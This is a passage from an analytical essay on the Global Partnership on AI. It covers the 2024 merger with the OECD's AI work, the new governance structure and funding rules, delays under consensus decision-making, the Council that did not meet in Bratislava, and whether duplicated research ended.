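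Bryson was also an insider and had reasons to be disappointed. But while Wyckoff welcomes the merger with the OECD, Backovsky and Bryson treat the OECD as one of several competing bodies, none of them ready to govern AI globally, and look to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Their agreement about the frustration is stronger evidence because they disagree with Wyckoff about the solution.

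It is harder to say who was responsible for the narrow reading. Governments seem unlikely to have imposed it entirely by themselves, because non-government members held a majority on the Steering Committee in 2021. The committee also cannot have applied it very strictly, since the climate report gave advice on regulation and carbon pricing under GPAI's name.

### Whether two bodies were better than one

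GPAI's supporters describe its work as complementary to the OECD's. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) presents GPAI as a way to close the gap between theory and practice, and IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, says the same about what makes GPAI unique. These are statements of purpose, and the OECD could say much the same about its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. GPAI's projects are better evidence that the work was complementary. Its portal for small businesses was a different service from the OECD's catalogue, and the Montreal centre supported the climate work that the OECD later used.

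In the Brookings commentary, Wyckoff himself also makes a more general argument for having several bodies. He calls groups of institutions that partly overlap and have no common superior "regime complexes". He accepts that they need coordination and can be inconsistent, but considers them stronger and more agile than a single institution, and harder for any one interest to capture. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, including Wyckoff, likewise prefer a distributed network to consolidating global AI governance.

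This is in slight tension with his support for merging GPAI into the OECD's AI work. The two positions are compatible if overlap is useful only between bodies independent enough to correct or replace each other. GPAI and the OECD had mostly the same member governments, the same principles and the same headquarters. If a dispute among the large democracies had blocked one, it would probably have blocked the other. GPAI added votes for six outside countries and experts who could publish without government approval, which contributed much more than a second set of company interviews in rich countries.

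There is little evidence of actual duplication. No government appears to have published an evaluation of GPAI's work, and the most detailed criticisms come from a former OECD director and a former GPAI nominee. The mandates clearly overlapped, and so did the studies of AI in the workplace. But the climate papers show that the two bodies could also cooperate under the same arrangement, and two pairs of studies are too few to establish whether duplication or cooperation was typical. The members gave no figure for the duplication. In the 2024 concept note, they expected a merger to reduce "costs and duplication" but left the new secretariat to find out where the expert groups duplicated each other.

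## Merging the two: the 2024 integrated partnership and its record

After the hosting talks failed, GPAI's members had until 30 June 2024 to decide where the partnership belonged. Their chair proposed a small working group, which 18 members initially joined. It met five times between January and May 2024 to discuss what GPAI should produce, how countries should take part, and who should run it.

### Two options and a deadline

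On 7 March, the working group offered the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body at the same meeting.

GPAI published the choice without the debate behind it, but the attractions of leaving the OECD are fairly clear. Ministers had promised three months earlier to strengthen GPAI's independent identity, and a separate GPAI could have kept its two-thirds votes and its experts' right to publish without government approval. But the members, who had just spent a year failing to agree on something simpler, would have had less than four months to find a new host or create their own legal body, hire staff and raise the money.

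The OECD could offer staff, rules and a regular budget at once. Brookings adds that GPAI's work could feed directly into the OECD's policy recommendations, because delegates to the Working Party on AI Governance would take part in the same discussions. The six GPAI countries outside the OECD had the most to gain from this, since they had no vote there.

The Executive Council's conditions were to keep GPAI's name and identity, include a wide range of countries, make sure the operation served its members, and keep a role for the experts and the Expert Support Centres. On 4 June the Council approved a draft on condition that the secretariat clarify the centres' role. One member, which GPAI did not name, then asked for clearer language on equal treatment and control of the budget. The final version went to ministers on 26 June under a written procedure in which silence counted as consent.

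GPAI ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July 2024. In their declaration, they recalled their promise of an independent identity for GPAI and announced an integrated partnership with the OECD. The Indian government announced the agreement that evening in the Press Information Bureau's *GPAI members come to a consensus about the future vision of GPAI* (2024). The partnership initially had 44 member countries (OECD, 2024).

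### Four bodies and one secretariat

The members based the new structure on parts of both organisations.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers of all members | Gives high-level direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions, normally once a year |
| Plenary | Representatives of all members | Decides on the work programme, budget, publications and new members, at least twice a year |
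| Steering Group | Interested governments, the support centres, the heads of the expert groups, and bodies representing business, unions, civil society and engineers | Prepares proposals for the Plenary but takes no decisions |
| Expert community | Experts whom members nominate or the secretariat invites | Gives advice and works on projects |

One secretariat at the OECD serves all of them. Unlike the old GPAI secretariat, it also works on the substance of projects. A report in the agreed programme now goes through these steps:

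1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
3. The secretariat writes the full text in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary approves the text for publication with the GPAI and OECD logos.

Governments now have the final say over the text of projects that experts lead. In return, the experts can work on subjects that GPAI used to avoid, because the Plenary discusses AI governance and approves policy analysis. A critic of the old ban, such as Bryson, could now contribute to such a study but would need the governments' agreement to publish it as GPAI's work.

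### A separate label for the experts

The members left the experts and support centres a way around this procedure. They can run projects outside the official programme under an "affiliated brand", with a logo that shows a link to GPAI but is visibly different. They must tell the members through the secretariat, and the members then have three weeks to comment, though the plan mentions no veto. The plan also rules out money from the partnership's budget, so the projects depend on the centres' national funding and on other supporters.

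The centres use the label "GPAI-associated" for projects such as a series of innovation workshops, where experts and officials develop ideas for new work. The workshops began in Montreal in 2023, continued in Paris and Tokyo, and in May 2026 left the centres' home cities for the first time, for Rio de Janeiro. According to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026), participants worked on AI literacy, cooperation on governance, local knowledge and the use of diverse cultures in training AI. Task forces were to turn their ideas into proposals for GPAI's 2027 programme, so work under the separate label can also lead into the official programme.

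The merger gave each centre a seat on the Steering Group and the right to speak, but not vote, in the Plenary. But the OECD secretariat, not the centres, is now responsible for carrying out the official programme. France and Canada thus gave up much of the control that some other governments had resented. France, Canada and Japan can still fund and organise what they like under the associated label.

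### How equal the footing is

GPAI promised its members "equal footing", with no distinctions between them in any part of its operation, whether or not they belong to the OECD. The choice of chairs fits this promise, since each pair has combined a country outside the OECD with one inside it: India and Slovakia in late 2024, Serbia and Slovakia in 2025, and Singapore and Korea in 2026. The planned 2024 Steering Group had sixteen government members, counting the EU. Two of them, India and Serbia, were from outside the OECD, about the same share as in the whole partnership.

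The promise is weakest on funding. Most of the secretariat's funding comes from the OECD's core budget, to which all OECD countries contribute. The original six members outside the OECD each owe a flat fee of EUR 20,000 a year, or EUR 120,000 in total, down from EUR 324,000 under the old equal shares. The sixteen OECD countries that had not belonged to GPAI joined without paying a separate fee.

This gave GPAI a steadier income but less control over it. The partnership approves its own budget by consensus, but only as part of the overall OECD budget, which the OECD's members adopt. India, which is not an OECD member, can therefore block a GPAI budget in the Plenary but has no vote on how much the OECD spends on AI work. After a member asked for clarification in June 2024, this arrangement was put in writing but not changed.

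OECD committees can also approve work on subjects GPAI covers. In July 2025 the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, the parent of the Working Party, approved a report on how developers collect data to train AI, according to CADE's *OECD publishes policy paper on mapping data collection mechanism for AI training*. The Plenary may have discussed the report beforehand. Some GPAI members outside the OECD also take part in the committee, but GPAI membership does not seem to include a seat on it. Members therefore have equal footing inside the partnership, but the OECD can still do AI work through bodies where they do not.

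### The first tests of consensus

Now that consensus has replaced the two-thirds votes, a single member can hold up the work programme or a report.

The first Plenary met in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024, and the two sets of experts met together for the first time the next day. The secretariat presented a draft programme for 2025 with around 20 projects. According to NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024), the Plenary put off the decision because some OECD countries were concerned about how the members would adopt the programme and how soon the work would start. Three weeks later, the secretariat could still give ministers only a preliminary outline. By June 2025 the Plenary was reviewing the programme's progress, so the members must have agreed on it in the meantime.

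One project in the draft concerned agentic AI, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In June 2025 the OECD secretariat and the Tokyo centre were still preparing to launch it, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). That November they presented plans to collect practical examples, and experts asked them to cover more regions and subjects. In June 2026 the secretariat and the centre reported findings from interviews with companies and other organisations, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). The findings came nineteen months after the draft, which is not unusual for international research but is a long time in this field.

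The first ministerial Council after the merger met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. In their declaration, ministers confirmed that the partnership would be called GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", and listed subjects for future work, from employment and data governance to biotechnology and sustainable agriculture (GPAI, 2024). They also promised to meet again in Bratislava.

The negotiations exposed a disagreement about UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. In July, GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. When someone suggested mentioning the recommendation in Belgrade five months later, the chair declined to reopen the text to add it because the members were "not fully aligned", according to the meeting summary (GPAI, 2025). The objection may have come from one of the sixteen new countries or from an old member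 that had changed its mind.

Adoption of the agreed text was delayed because one delegation, the EU according to Tanjug's *Begovic* (2024), needed more time for its internal procedures. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) shows that the EU's governments approved the text on 19 December, and Tanjug (2024) reported its official adoption a week later. The delay was a formality rather than a dispute, but it shows how consensus can make all members wait for the slowest one.

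### The Council that did not meet in Bratislava

In May 2025, Slovakia told its EU partners that it would host a GPAI summit on 25 and 26 November. The plan included a ministerial Council and a "Bratislava Declaration" to guide GPAI's work in 2026 (Council of the European Union, *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council*, 2025).

The Council almost certainly did not take place. Slovakia held an AI forum in Bratislava that week, but Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, lists the forum's three main events as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on skills. The official list, *GPAI Declarations*, has no entry for 2025. The Plenary met in Paris less than two weeks before the planned summit. NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) does not mention Bratislava, although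 NICT had reported on preparations for Belgrade the year before. GPAI has not publicly explained the change.

Ministers did meet under GPAI's name that year, in Paris on 9 February, the day before the AI Action Summit, part of a series of international AI summits. France hosted the meeting with Serbia and Slovakia and invited about 20 countries from outside the partnership, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. The Prime Minister of Canada reported attending the closing ceremony. But the meeting does not seem to have been the formal annual Council, which ministers had already agreed to hold in Bratislava, and ministers adopted no declaration in Paris.

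The next Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, more than fourteen months after Belgrade, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. Under the 2024 plan, the chairs were expected to host and pay, and the Council was expected to issue a declaration or statement each year. Instead, India hosted the meeting, and the two chairs, from Singapore and Korea, issued a summary of the discussion. Chairs can usually write such a summary without negotiating every sentence, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than a declaration. The chairs may have chosen a summary to avoid difficult negotiations, or simply because it was convenient at a busy summit.

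The Plenary met again in Paris in June 2026 and was due to meet in December to discuss projects for 2027. As of 5 December, there was no public sign that the December meeting had taken place or that ministers had held a second Council that year.

Ministers praised the merger's success in their New Delhi summary, but they were judging their own work. The main outside source is Wyckoff, a former OECD director, who wrote for Brookings in September 2024, before there were any results. He expected the merger to give members more control and a more dependable budget, and thought the partnership was still "small enough to be agile and get things done". The budget rules support his prediction about funding. The delayed programme and the missed Council weaken his claim about agility, though the regular Plenaries suggest that routine work continued. Nobody outside the OECD and its members appears to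 have published an evaluation since.

### What the partnership produces

At the 2026 Council, the GPAI ministers named the projects they considered most important. Apart from the study of agentic AI and work on AI in agriculture, these were mostly online tools and databases that the OECD runs.

The OECD.AI Policy Navigator continues the Observatory's policy database and now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Governments supply entries, and OECD staff check or edit them. For example, Slovakia's national contact point added *MIRRI Information hub for artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), which describes a government website on AI law and policy, and an OECD analyst updated the entry the same day. The ministers also wanted live data on AI investment and computing capacity.

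The Hiroshima reporting framework grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the framework, these organisations submit public reports on how they manage risks, so that readers can compare them. The OECD has since moved to a second version and begun analysing the submissions in a blog series that starts with *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*. Ministers asked for a framework that is easier to use and attracts more participants.

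The AI Policy Toolkit is for governments still developing their AI policies. Officials can use it to map what their country already has, identify priorities and look up examples from elsewhere. The OECD is developing it with countries inside and outside GPAI. In March 2026, officials and experts from Southeast Asia discussed it at a workshop in Bangkok that Japan and the United Kingdom supported, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the Second Co-creation Workshop* (2026). This work may extend GPAI's reach more than its membership, which has grown by only two countries since the merger.

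The OECD uses the OECD.AI Index to assess how far countries have put the Recommendation into practice. ONE AI had a group working on an index before the merger.

Most of these products therefore continue OECD projects or carry out a G7 initiative. The agentic AI study is the clearest case of joint work, because the Tokyo centre collected the examples and the OECD secretariat shared responsibility for the project. GPAI kept its name, but the official programme looks much more like the OECD's earlier programme than GPAI's.

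### Whether the duplication ended

The members eliminated one kind of duplication, because a single secretariat now serves both governments and experts. It is harder to tell what happened to the overlapping research.

The Observatory's menu gives the impression that little has changed. In December 2026, the menu beside posts such as *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* still had an entry for each of GPAI's four old working groups. It listed "Data Governance" separately from "AI, Data & Privacy", and "Future of Work" separately from the OECD's own programme on work, innovation, productivity and skills.

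But the old groups behind those entries seem to be inactive. *Working Group on Data Governance* lists projects from 2024 as current and uses the Montreal centre's original name for the contact point. Its newest reports are from the first half of 2025. According to a disclaimer, GPAI planned them before the merger and its members did not approve them. On *The Future of Work*, the OECD presents its own research first, followed by the old GPAI group's mandate and an archive of its reports, but there is no sign of a joint research programme.

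The OECD's groups have lasted better. *AI, Data & Privacy* describes its expert group as a working body but gives no dates for its activities. DeMello's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* reports that the group on AI futures met around the time of the first Plenary. The OECD now counts more than 500 people in the single expert community and says its working groups follow the partnership's programme.

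It seems most likely that GPAI's groups faded out while several of the OECD's continued. The 2024 plan required the secretariat to look for gaps and duplication among them, but neither GPAI nor the OECD appears to have published the results or announced merging any groups. Without that information, or a list of projects members dropped or combined, outsiders cannot measure how much duplication the merger removed.

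Similar studies still appear. The OECD's 2025 report on training data covered web scraping, voluntary donations, commercial licences and open datasets. In 2026 a GPAI-associated project published *From scraping to ethical data sharing*, based on 25 interviews and two workshops. The Observatory's post about it, *Rethinking AI data*, cites the OECD's work on the looming shortage of usable data, so the project team at least knew of the earlier research. An OECD committee approved the 2025 report, while the 2026 report came out under the associated label, which does not require government approval.
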